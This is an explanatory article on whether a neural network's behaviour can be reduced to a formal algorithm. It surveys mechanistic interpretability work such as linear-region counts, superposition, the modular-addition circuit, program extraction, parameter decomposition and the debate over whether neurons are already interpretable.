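# Can a neural network's behaviour be reduced to a formal algorithm?

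## What it means to reduce a neural network to an algorithm

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple units, with numerical settings that come from training on examples, not from a programmer. Such networks classify images, translate text and produce the answers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An algorithm is a finite procedure of exactly defined steps, such as long division. Every neural network is an algorithm in a trivial sense, because it runs on a computer, which only carries out exact steps. Researchers disagree about whether a much shorter algorithm, built from parts that a person can understand, also describes what the network does.

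Mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for such descriptions, explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) contrast it with behavioural study, which examines only how the network's outputs depend on its inputs.

### Neurons, weights and layers

A neuron, the basic unit of a network, receives several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple fixed function to the total. For inputs x1 and x2, weights w1 and w2 and bias b, the total is s = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b. One popular function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(s) = max(0, s), which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive totals unchanged. Another is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Without these functions, a network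 of any depth would be equivalent to a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. With them, a large enough network can approximate any continuous function, as Albarghouthi (2021) explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*.

Neurons form layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Training adjusts the weights and biases (both called "weights" from here on) until the outputs fit the examples, and after that the weights stay fixed. The activations, the numbers the neurons compute for a given input, change with every input. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, add a component called attention that moves information between positions in a text, but they too have fixed weights and changing activations.

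A neuron with two inputs, both weights equal to 1 and a bias of −1 outputs ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). If each input is 0 (false) or 1 (true), the output is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, so the neuron acts as an AND gate. In *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, Bates (2026) gives this formula and similar ones for NOT, OR and XOR, and uses them to build networks that simulate a chosen Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a general computer) step by step. Every weight in these compiled networks has a known purpose because Bates's software set it for that purpose.

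Training, rather than a programmer, sets a network's weights. Suppose a neuron with the same formula appeared in a trained image classifier, where x1 was high for photographs with wheels, x2 was high for photographs with windows, and the output fed a car detector. A researcher who called this neuron an AND gate would need evidence.

### The exact descriptions that already exist

The equations of any trained network, with the weights filled in, are already a complete formal description of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call the step-by-step record of a network's computation on one input the "straightforward explanation". They note that this record amounts to a formal proof that the network returns a particular output for that input, but is a poor explanation because it is neither concise nor illuminating. *Property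 Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) similarly notes that a network is itself a mapping from inputs to outputs, "but of course this is uninteresting".

ReLU networks have a second exact description, as a list of linear pieces. Each ReLU neuron is either off (its output is zero) or on (its output equals its weighted sum), and with two inputs the border between these modes is a straight line in the input plane. In any region where no neuron switches mode, the whole network computes one linear formula. The AND neuron has two pieces, 0 where x1 + x2 is at most 1 and x1 + x2 − 1 everywhere else.

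How long can the list get? Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, count the pieces by counting the regions into which such borders cut the space of inputs. For two inputs the argument is short. A new line that crosses m existing lines falls into m + 1 segments, and each segment cuts one region in two, so the count runs 1, 2, 4, 7, 11 and onwards. For n neurons in a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) and d inputs, the maximum is

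C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d),

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. Twenty neurons with two inputs give at most 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 pieces. The same twenty neurons with ten inputs give up to 616,666.

The maximum number of pieces grows much faster with depth. Pascanu and colleagues show that for a network with d inputs and k layers of n neurons each, the maximum grows at least in proportion to ⌊n/d⌋^(k−1) · n^d, where the brackets mean rounding down. With two inputs and five layers of twenty neurons, the first factor alone is 10,000, whereas a single layer of a hundred neurons can have at most 5,051 pieces. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) proves that counting the pieces of a particular network is #P-hard even with one hidden layer. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose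 solutions a computer can check quickly.

The list can even be written as a decision tree, which looks like symbolic reasoning. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every ReLU network without loops is exactly equivalent to some decision tree. Each branching tests which side of a border the input lies on, and each leaf holds the linear formula for that region. If "formal algorithm" meant only "exact symbolic procedure", this theorem would show that every such network can be reduced to one.

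Listing the network's linear pieces does not settle the question, because the list is a worse description than the network itself. The network with twenty hidden neurons, two inputs and one output has 81 weights. Its 211 pieces need three numbers each, which makes 633, not counting those needed to describe the borders. The list also loses structure. Pascanu and colleagues observe that the pieces of a deep network are not independent, because many of them depend on the same weights, and they connect this sharing with the network's ability to generalise to new inputs. If someone asks why the network classified a photograph as a car, the list provides only a region number and some coefficients.

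### What a useful reduction would add

A useful reduction would be shorter than the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression. For example, a few equations and a starting position can replace a long table of a pendulum's positions, and someone who knows the equations can also predict positions that were never in the table. They also ask that the length of an explanation grow more slowly than the number of weights, and that it not depend on the number of possible inputs.

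The description must also have parts that mean something to a reader. A zip file is shorter than the document inside it but harder to read. Each part also needs an exact definition, which separates an algorithm from a suggestive story. The exact input-output rule that an explanation assigns to one part of the network is called that part's component function. For the neuron in the car example, the proposed component function is AND.

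Finally, the description must be true of the network's inner workings as well as its outputs. "Both are true" is equivalent to "neither is false", so a network of three neurons can compute AND as ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x1) − ReLU(1 − x2)). For all inputs between 0 and 1, including fractions, this network and the single neuron give identical outputs. But two of the three neurons compute "x1 is false" and "x2 is false", quantities that appear nowhere in the single neuron. At (2, 0), which is outside that range, the single neuron outputs 1 and the three-neuron network outputs 0. A researcher who had tested only inputs between 0 and 1 and compared only outputs could have attributed the wrong mechanism to either network and so mispredicted its output at (2, 0).

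Faithfulness is how closely an explanation's computation matches the network's, by a stated measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match.

### Behaviour, mechanism and representation

Much confusion in this debate comes from the word "specify", which can apply to three different things about a network.

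One thing to formalise is a network's behaviour, meaning which outputs should follow which inputs. Proofs about ordinary software often cover all of its behaviour. In 1949 Alan Turing proved that a small program always returns the factorial of its input, which was possible because the factorial has a mathematical definition. Albarghouthi calls the equivalent for neural networks unrealistic, since nobody can mathematically define recognising a cat or translating English into Hindi, which is exactly why people use neural networks for such tasks. Partial specifications are still possible. For example, an aircraft's collision-avoidance network should turn right when an intruder approaches from the left, and an image classifier should not change its answer when a few pixels change. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* describes a method for extracting such statements from a trained network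 as contracts, which state that every input satisfying a condition σ leads to an output satisfying a property P. All of these are formal specifications, meaning statements precise enough to be checked for truth, but they don't describe how the network arrives at its output.

A network's mechanism is distinct from its behaviour. A specification of the mechanism describes which part of the network computes which component function and how the parts connect. It can be exact even when the behaviour has no definition. For example, in a network that recognises cars, we can check whether a neuron outputs 1 if and only if both of its inputs are 1, even if no one can define a car.

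The remaining object is what the network's weights and activations represent. Calling the weight on x1 "the contribution of wheels to the verdict that this is a car" assumes that x1 stands for wheels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for this from the philosopher Harding. The activation must carry information about wheels, so that someone could predict from it whether the picture contains one. The network must use that information, so that erasing it makes performance worse. The activation must also be able to misrepresent, so that copying in its value from a picture with wheels makes the network more likely to treat a wheelless picture as having them. Experiments can test each condition, but the results are a matter of degree, and "wheel", like "cat", has no mathematical definition. A circuit can therefore have exact gates but inputs whose meaning is inexact, and a person may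 accept the formal account of the mechanism while doubting the account of what it represents.

Many authors sort these questions using three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 for analysing any information-processing system. The computational level covers what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers how a physical medium carries out those steps. For the neuron in the car example, the computational level is "report whether wheels and windows are both present", the algorithmic level is "add the two signals and subtract a threshold", and the implementation level is the multiplications on a chip. The scheme is less helpful for a whole trained network. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that without some prior interpretation, the only available candidate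 for "the algorithm" is the network's ordinary run from input to output, which is the trivial reduction again. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that neural networks blur the line between the algorithmic and implementation levels. Even in the car example, "add the two signals and subtract a threshold" describes the steps but also fairly describes the weights.

### When is a neuron an AND gate?

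A neuron with the output sigmoid(10·x1 + 10·x2 − 15) is a smoother version of the ReLU neuron. Both resemble AND gates, but neither behaves exactly like one, for different reasons.

| Inputs | AND | ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) | sigmoid(10·x1 + 10·x2 − 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.0000003 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.007 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.993 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | undefined | 0.2 | 0.047 |
| (0.8, 0.8) | undefined | 0.6 | 0.73 |
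| (2, 0) | undefined | 1 | 0.993 |

Evaluating the ReLU neuron on all four pairs of 0s and 1s proves that it computes AND exactly on those inputs. The proof does not cover other inputs. Activations in a trained network are real numbers, and at (0.6, 0.6) the neuron outputs 0.2, whereas a logic gate outputs only 0 or 1.

The sigmoid neuron never meets the definition exactly, but it satisfies a looser, equally formal specification: if each input lies within 0.1 of 0 or 1, the output lies within 0.05 of the correct answer. The worst cases are (0.9, 0.9), which gives 0.953, and (1.1, 0.1), which gives 0.047. Because the sigmoid neuron shrinks small errors, a long chain of such neurons stays close to true logic. The ReLU neuron is exact for inputs of 0 and 1, but it can double small errors. Two inputs of 0.9 produce 0.8, two inputs of 0.8 produce 0.6, and two inputs of 0.6 produce 0.2, so after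 three gates a "true" has nearly turned into a "false". The sigmoid neuron can also increase larger errors. At (0.8, 0.8) its output is 0.73, which is further from 1 than its inputs were.

Whether either neuron "is" an AND gate thus depends on the inputs that reach it and on how much error the description allows, and the weights alone determine neither. If no picture raises x1 as high as 2, the failure at (2, 0) does no harm, but that depends on the pictures and the earlier layers. One could instead describe the ReLU neuron as measuring how far the combined evidence for wheels and windows exceeds 1. That description is exact for every input, but it nearly restates the formula. The more an account relies on such descriptions, the closer it comes to the network's own equations.

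### Features, circuits and replacement networks

In real networks, the first difficulty is finding the parts. A feature is a property of the input, such as the presence of a wheel, that some part of the network's activations tracks. Barez and colleagues also require that strengthening or suppressing those activations change the network's behaviour in the expected direction. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections said to carry out one task. The XOR gate, which outputs true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, is a small example. No single neuron of the kind described above can compute XOR, so Bates feeds the outputs of an OR gate and a NAND gate (an AND gate with its output reversed) into an AND gate.

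Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network can store more features than it has neurons by letting their directions (patterns of activation across many neurons) overlap. This overlap makes the features interfere with each other. Two features can share even a single number. Let the number be f1 − f2, where each feature is usually zero and otherwise positive. A positive value then means f1 is present, a negative value means f2 is, and a ReLU can pick out either. When both are present at once, they cancel and the reading is wrong. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that as features become rarer, ReLU decoding of two features from one dimension approaches perfect recovery, while any linear decoding leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. Barez and colleagues caution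 that superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models, because neurons with several meanings can arise in other ways.

A network can use the same neurons to compute many functions, just as it can use them to store many features, so a neuron need not correspond to a single logic gate. The obvious way to compute the AND of every pair among m yes-or-no variables takes one neuron per pair, or 4,950 neurons for 100 variables. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes a construction in which the number of neurons grows only as about m^(2/3), provided few variables are true at once. Each neuron checks whether at least two variables in some random subset are true, and averaging the neurons whose subsets contain a given pair approximates that pair's AND. Because each AND is spread across many neurons, a search for AND gates neuron by neuron would find none.

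Researchers often study a replacement network, a more readable network that they train to imitate part of the original. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations from a large set of candidate features, only a few of which are active for any given input. A transcoder uses similarly sparse features to imitate how a layer computes its output from its input. The residual is whatever the replacement fails to reproduce. A circuit found in a replacement network directly describes the replacement, and the residual limits what researchers can conclude from it about the original.

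Circuits that researchers find in the original network also explain only part of its behaviour. Researchers commonly test a circuit's faithfulness by disabling it to see whether the behaviour degrades, and by disrupting everything else to see whether the behaviour survives. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits rarely pass both tests while staying small, and typically account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour. In a stricter kind of test, causal abstraction, researchers check whether intervening on an algorithm's variables has the same effects as intervening on the matching parts of the network.

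None of these terms has an agreed formal basis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that approaches differ even in what they explain. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) remarks that researchers still share no formal definition of a "mechanistic description". People who disagree about whether a network reduces to an algorithm may therefore also disagree about what would count as a reduction.

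Four positions recur in the literature. Some researchers hold that training leaves real programs in the weights, and that people can recover these programs and write them out part by part. Others reply that learned weights only approximate gates, detectors and lookups, so any exact definition misdescribes the network to some degree. A third group argues that a formal account is possible only if it includes statistics and error, stating how often and how closely a description matches the network. A fourth group considers a complete formal account the wrong goal, and places more value on partial knowledge that is good enough to predict, monitor or correct a network.

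## The view that trained networks contain recoverable programs

Researchers who expect exact recovery compare a trained network to compiled software. A programmer writes source code with named variables and separate functions, and a compiler turns it into machine instructions that hardly anyone can read. A decompiler turns those instructions back into readable code. It cannot restore the original names or comments, but it can recover the procedure, and an engineer can check the result by running both versions side by side. On this view, a network's weights correspond to the machine instructions, and a readable program can be recovered from them. A trained network, unlike compiled software, never had source code, which weakens the comparison. The case for the view therefore rests on examples in which someone has found a program in a network and tested it.

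### The claims of *Zoom In*

The best-known statement of the view is *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which makes three claims based on a study of InceptionV1, an image classifier. The first is that features are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions in a layer's activations. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously. The third, called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

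The claim about circuits makes a program seem recoverable. A researcher who knows what the neurons at both ends of a connection respond to can also interpret the weight between them. InceptionV1 contains a car detector much like the one imagined earlier, which responds to windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom. In a larger circuit spanning four layers, one set of neurons detects left-facing dog heads and another detects right-facing ones. Each set inhibits the other, and later neurons respond to either orientation. The circuit computes "a left-facing head or a right-facing head", and somewhat resembles XOR. Olah and colleagues write that one can "literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights", and they report circuits that implement AND, OR and XOR over visual features.

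They also said how such a reading could fail. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights, and if the circuit is small enough, they can work out the prediction mathematically. For the curve detectors, they set all the weights by hand, following their own account of the circuit, and got similar behaviour.

Olah and colleagues called their claims "deliberately speculative", and their evidence for universality was anecdotal, consisting of a couple of low-level features that appeared in several image classifiers. They also described an obstacle, a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. The InceptionV1 neuron became a standard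 example of superposition.

### Why a network that generalises should contain a rule

Proponents of this view expect trained networks to contain structure because networks can answer correctly on inputs they were not trained on. Addition modulo 113, for example, works like a clock with 113 hours, where 0 follows 112, so 60 + 70 gives 17 rather than 130. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. Suppose a network trains on 30 per cent of them, about 3,830 pairs. If it only memorised those answers, it would have to guess the rest and would be right about once in 113 tries. If it answers nearly all the unseen pairs correctly, its weights must hold some regularity that covers pairs outside the training data and is more compact than a table of answers.

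Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, tracked a network as it moved from memorising its training pairs to using a general mechanism. The network memorised those pairs early but did badly on the others until around 10,000 passes through the data, when it abruptly began to answer nearly all of them correctly. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. The change inside the network was gradual. Over roughly the first 1,400 passes it memorised. From then until about pass 9,400, the general mechanism grew while test performance stayed poor. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised answers faded and test performance jumped. Nanda and colleagues attribute the fading to weight decay, a penalty on large weights, because the general mechanism needs smaller weights than memorisation does. Their networks did not grok without weight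 decay or some similar pressure.

The argument establishes only that a generalising network contains some regularity, which need not come in parts that a person can name. Addition also has a short rule that mathematicians already knew, whereas nobody has one for predicting English text.

### The algorithm for addition modulo 113

Nanda and colleagues then identified the regularity, and their result remains the main evidence for exact recovery. The network is a transformer with one layer, four attention heads (parallel attention units) and 512 ReLU neurons. It receives a, b and an equals sign, and outputs 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer c. Its answer is the c with the highest score.

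The algorithm turns addition into rotation. It uses a few frequencies, w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number. In the network studied most closely, k takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For each frequency, the embedding (the table of weights that converts each input number into activations) places the number n on a circle at the angle w·n and stores the cosine and sine of that angle.

Take a = 60 and b = 70 with k = 14. The number 60 lands at 156.1 degrees, with cosine −0.914 and sine 0.405. The number 70 lands at 242.1 degrees, with cosine −0.468 and sine −0.884. The attention heads and neurons then combine the two by the angle-addition identities from school trigonometry:

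cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb) = 0.79

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb) = 0.62

These are the coordinates of a point at 38.2 degrees, which is 156.1 + 242.1 minus a full turn. No step subtracts 113, because 130 and 17 already lie at the same point on the circle.

The last weights compare this point with every candidate answer c, using another identity:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

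For c = 17 the two angles coincide and the result is 1, the largest value a cosine can take. A single frequency separates the candidates poorly, however. At k = 14 the number 25 lies only 3.2 degrees from 17, so it scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the cosines for all five frequencies. They all equal 1 at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere. With equal weight on each frequency, the scores for some candidates are:

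| Candidate c | Score at k = 14 alone | Sum over all five frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

Among the wrong answers, 33 and 1 tie for the highest score. The real network weights the frequencies somewhat unequally, so the full description of its output is a sum of terms α·cos(w(a+b−c)), with one fitted coefficient α for each frequency. Five frequencies and five coefficients therefore replace about 226,000 weights.

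### How much of the network the formula reproduces

The formula, fitted to the network's logits, explains 95 per cent of their variance across all inputs and candidate answers. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with the formula's values, the loss (the average prediction error) fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The formula therefore performs the task better than the network does, and the part of the logits it leaves unexplained makes the network's answers slightly worse on balance.

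Removal experiments support the same conclusion. The final weights use almost entirely ten directions in the neurons' activations, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss. Deleting them and keeping everything else raised it to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability (about 4.73). The rest of the network therefore cannot produce the behaviour without them, whereas many circuit studies show only that a circuit is sufficient to produce a behaviour.

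The formula matches the network's internal activity less closely. The embedding contains a sixth frequency that later parts hardly use. The identities require products of sines and cosines, which the attention heads and ReLU neurons only approximate. For k = 14, the network's version of the first identity has coefficients of 44.6 and 43.6, which should be equal. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple polynomial in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains more than 85 per cent of the neuron's variance. Replacing those 433 neurons with their polynomials raised the loss by only 3 per cent and changed no answers, so the approximations have little effect on performance, but the formula does not give the network's exact activations.

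Other researchers have found the same structure. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes strong evidence for the result and builds on it to test universality across related mathematical tasks. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) finds the algorithm in a recurrent network, a quite different design that reads its input one item at a time, and shows by altering the weights that accuracy depends on the frequencies. The details vary between networks. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), one-layer networks without attention use about half as many frequencies as the modulus, which would be 56 for modulus 113, while one-layer transformers use far fewer. Different training settings can also produce a different mechanism, such as the "Pizza" algorithm.

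### Whether "fully reverse-engineered" is an overstatement

Nanda and colleagues wrote in their abstract that they "fully reverse engineer" the learned algorithm. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, object to such wording. Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, they sort evidence into three levels. Observation shows that an activation and a behaviour occur together. Intervention shows that changing the activation changes the behaviour. Counterfactual evidence shows what would have happened in a particular case, and they also place claims that a mechanism is necessary or unique at this level. A phrase like "the algorithm" suggests uniqueness, but deleting components and measuring the damage provides only interventional evidence.

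Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 185 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. They found that 53.5 per cent could be read as claiming more than the method supports, or 47 per cent when they did not count gaps that came only from conventional phrasing. Language models did most of the labelling and agreed only moderately about how strong each claim was, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Joshi and colleagues also say that the audit measures how readers might interpret the wording and does not show that the findings are unreliable.

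One pattern they describe is a paper's claim of "fully reverse-engineering" based on deletion experiments and weight analysis. They don't name the paper, but the phrases match Nanda and colleagues' abstract. They then defend the result on the grounds that several groups have replicated it, different methods converge on it, it makes specific predictions that could have failed, and the mathematical setting leaves little room for rival explanations.

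That judgement seems right. "Fully" is too strong for an account that leaves 79 neurons poorly described, but the claim that this network adds by rotation is among the best-supported in the field. This is partly because the network has only 12,769 possible inputs. Researchers can test all of them, which is impossible with a language model, so they don't have to assume that the formula holds on untested inputs.

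### Extracting programs automatically

The modular-addition analysis took a great deal of manual work. If networks contain programs, software should be able to extract some of them. In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud and colleagues (2024) tried to automate the extraction with MIPS, a system that converts small recurrent networks into Python code.

A recurrent network carries forward a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each item of its input to the next. Suppose a network learns to add two binary numbers digit by digit, from the right. It needs to remember only whether there is a 1 to carry. If its hidden states fall into two tight clusters, one for "carry" and one for "no carry", software can replace the list of real numbers with a single bit. MIPS searches for such discrete codes, either clusters that it can relabel as bits or regular grids that it can relabel as whole numbers.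 It then runs the network and records the next code and output for each combination of code and input. The result is a finite-state machine, a table of states and the transitions between them. Finally, MIPS looks for a short Boolean or integer formula that reproduces the table, and writes it out as Python. For binary addition, the output digit is the XOR of the two digits and the carry, and the new carry is 1 when at least two of the three are 1.

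MIPS solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. GPT-4, which wrote programs for the same tasks directly, solved 30 and failed 13 that MIPS solved. Current language models write such programs easily, so the comparison is out of date. The extraction method still matters because it derived its code from a network's learned states, without using human-written programs. However, it works only when the hidden states fall into clusters or onto a grid, and it fails on networks that store the same information in a continuous or irregular form. It recovered no working program for the other 30 tasks, even though the networks were small and the problems were known to have exact solutions.

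### Taking the weights apart

Language models have no known solution to compare against, and their hidden states do not reduce to a few bits. A line of work called parameter decomposition therefore looks for the program's parts in the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training stores mechanisms in the weights, the weights are the natural place to look for them. The features of a replacement network, by contrast, have no direct counterpart among the original weights.

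Early versions of the approach worked only on toy networks. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) tested one on a network whose weights the researchers had written by hand, so that they knew the right answer. The method recovered "approximately correct" components, but some contained weights that the original network lacked, and small changes in the method's settings produced very different results. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq and Braun, 2025) introduced a version that was more stable, needed less computation and identified known mechanisms in toy networks more accurately. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to language models, using a method called VPD to decompose a small but complete one.

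The weights between two layers form a grid of numbers, the weight matrix W. VPD writes each matrix as a sum of simple pieces. A piece consists of two lists of numbers, V and U. For incoming activations x it outputs

U × (V · x),

which means that it measures how strongly the pattern V is present in x and adds that much of the pattern U to the output. Each piece therefore has an exact component function. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows the method to separate mechanisms that share the same neurons through superposition.

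Any matrix can be split into such pieces in endless ways, so the method needs criteria for choosing a split. Bushnaq and colleagues require the pieces to add up to the original weights, with an extra piece for any leftover. They also require that only a few pieces matter for any given input, and that removing the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, leaves the network's output almost unchanged. Testing different combinations is necessary because the effects of two pieces can cancel out. Suppose that on some input one piece adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removed them together would count both as irrelevant. Removing either one alone changes the output, so VPD counts both as important. VPD cannot try every combination, so it tries random ones and ones that an optimiser chooses to change the output as much as possible.

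Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a model with four layers and 67 million weights. They left out the matrices that convert words to activations and back, and split the remaining 24 matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 did anything. On average, only 205 of these matter at any one position in a text. Many have readable roles. For instance, two pieces in an attention layer together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". They also changed part of how the model handles emotion words by editing pieces by hand, which required the kind of prediction about edited weights that *Zoom In* had called for.

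With every piece switched on except the leftover, the loss is 2.72, against 2.71 for the original model. Switching off the supposedly irrelevant pieces raises it to between 2.84 and 3.02, depending on the method. These increases are substantial, since the original model had already reached a loss of 2.84 after 27 per cent of its training and 3.02 after 8 per cent. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that left GPT-4 at the 10 per cent level when it replaced a single layer.

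The hardest test is a search for ways of scaling down the pieces marked as irrelevant that damage the model's output. After 20 steps of search, the KL divergence between the decomposed model's predictions and the original's is 0.83, where zero means identical predictions. It rises to 25.3 after 160 steps and 40.2 after 320, so the supposedly irrelevant pieces can still wreck the output. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete resistance to such attacks would not necessarily be desirable. Still, a decompiled program would not count as finished if its unused functions could crash it.

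Another gap is that the decomposition gives an exact formula for every piece but relies on a separate neural network, trained for the purpose, to determine which pieces matter on which input. That network's weights are also unexplained, so a reader can learn when a piece comes into play only from the network's output and whatever pattern people notice in the examples. Bushnaq and colleagues also say in a footnote that one would first have to accept, as a matter of philosophy, that "ground truth" mechanisms exist in networks larger than toy models.

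Researchers are studying larger models, but only parts of them. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) compares decomposition methods on one weight matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B.

### The claim that neurons are already the parts

Researchers may not need to search for new parts to describe a network. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's ordinary neurons (those in its MLP layers, which alternate with attention) give descriptions as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders, and used them to trace circuits neuron by neuron. Nick Cammarata made the broader case in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay for the company Goodfire. He disputes evidence that he had helped to establish as a co-author of *Zoom In*.

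Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic examples of superposition. In his new reading, reported in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), the cat-and-car neuron detects pointed, V-shaped contours. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and rounded shapes push its activation the other way. A V shape does not obviously explain the cat legs that Olah and colleagues also listed. Cammarata attributes most such mixtures to neurons starting with one meaning and acquiring related ones during training. For example, one language-model neuron responds first to "iy", then to "diy", and then to "do it yourself".

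He supports this with counts. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. In a version with a better architecture but the same size and training data, he finds that 99 to 100 per cent are. In 2023, his team at OpenAI interpreted 1.7 per cent of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. The Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports that he now judges about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 to have one main meaning. A preliminary audit of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, puts the share at about 90 per cent, with another 7 per cent or so doing two related jobs. The Qwen figures count "poles", which treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *I Can See Everything* (2026) that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable.

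In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Goodfire's technical companion published on 10 November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable units of computation". To test sparsity, they kept only the most active neurons in each layer for each token (a word or part of a word), set the others to zero and measured the loss. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that sends each token through a few of its many blocks of neurons, keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks raised the loss by 2.9 per cent. They left one always-active block untouched. They also had AI agents describe each neuron. Their tests of these descriptions included using them to simulate when the neuron would fire and constructing new inputs to activate it.

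These sparsity figures come from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models, each allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model needs for each token falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the total number of neurons rises about twentyfold. Even if every neuron had a perfect description, explaining how a large model handles one token would therefore involve far more neurons than explaining how a small model does.

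*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, gives independent support for the view that neurons are readable. Shone and Dunlap studied what each neuron adds to a model's output, whereas most earlier work studied what makes it fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for both John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and the evangelist John. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, although its triggers alone look like an arbitrary mixture. An existing automated description of those triggers did not mention John.

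Neel Nanda, who led the modular-addition study and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, is unconvinced that this changes much. In the IBTimes UK report, he objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still seem to have more than one meaning. According to the Hindustan Times, he also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does cannot guarantee a complete understanding.

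Even if Cammarata's numbers are right, being able to name what a neuron detects does not give it a formal definition. The expression cos(w(a+b)) gives a number for each of the 12,769 possible inputs, so Nanda and colleagues could replace the network's own values with their formula and measure the effect. The description "detects V shapes" implies that a fox's face will raise the activation more than a snail's shell will, but not by how much, or what happens with a blunt V. Someone also has to decide what counts as a V before anyone can check the description. Simulation tests narrow this gap, but a human or machine still has to interpret the English description to turn it into numbers.

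The John neuron's effect is easier to define than the condition that makes it fire. Whenever it fires, it adds a multiple of one fixed list of numbers to the model's running activations, and researchers can calculate exactly how that list affects the score for "John". The firing condition has to cover a hacking tool, an evangelist and presumably many other Johns, and the only exact description of it so far is the neuron's own weighted sum.

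## The view that learned weights only approximate such structures

Some researchers expect most of a trained network to be like the John neuron, whose firing no short rule yet describes exactly. They agree that networks contain rough versions of gates, detectors and lookups, but they think the match is never exact and that only the learned weights describe the network's behaviour exactly.

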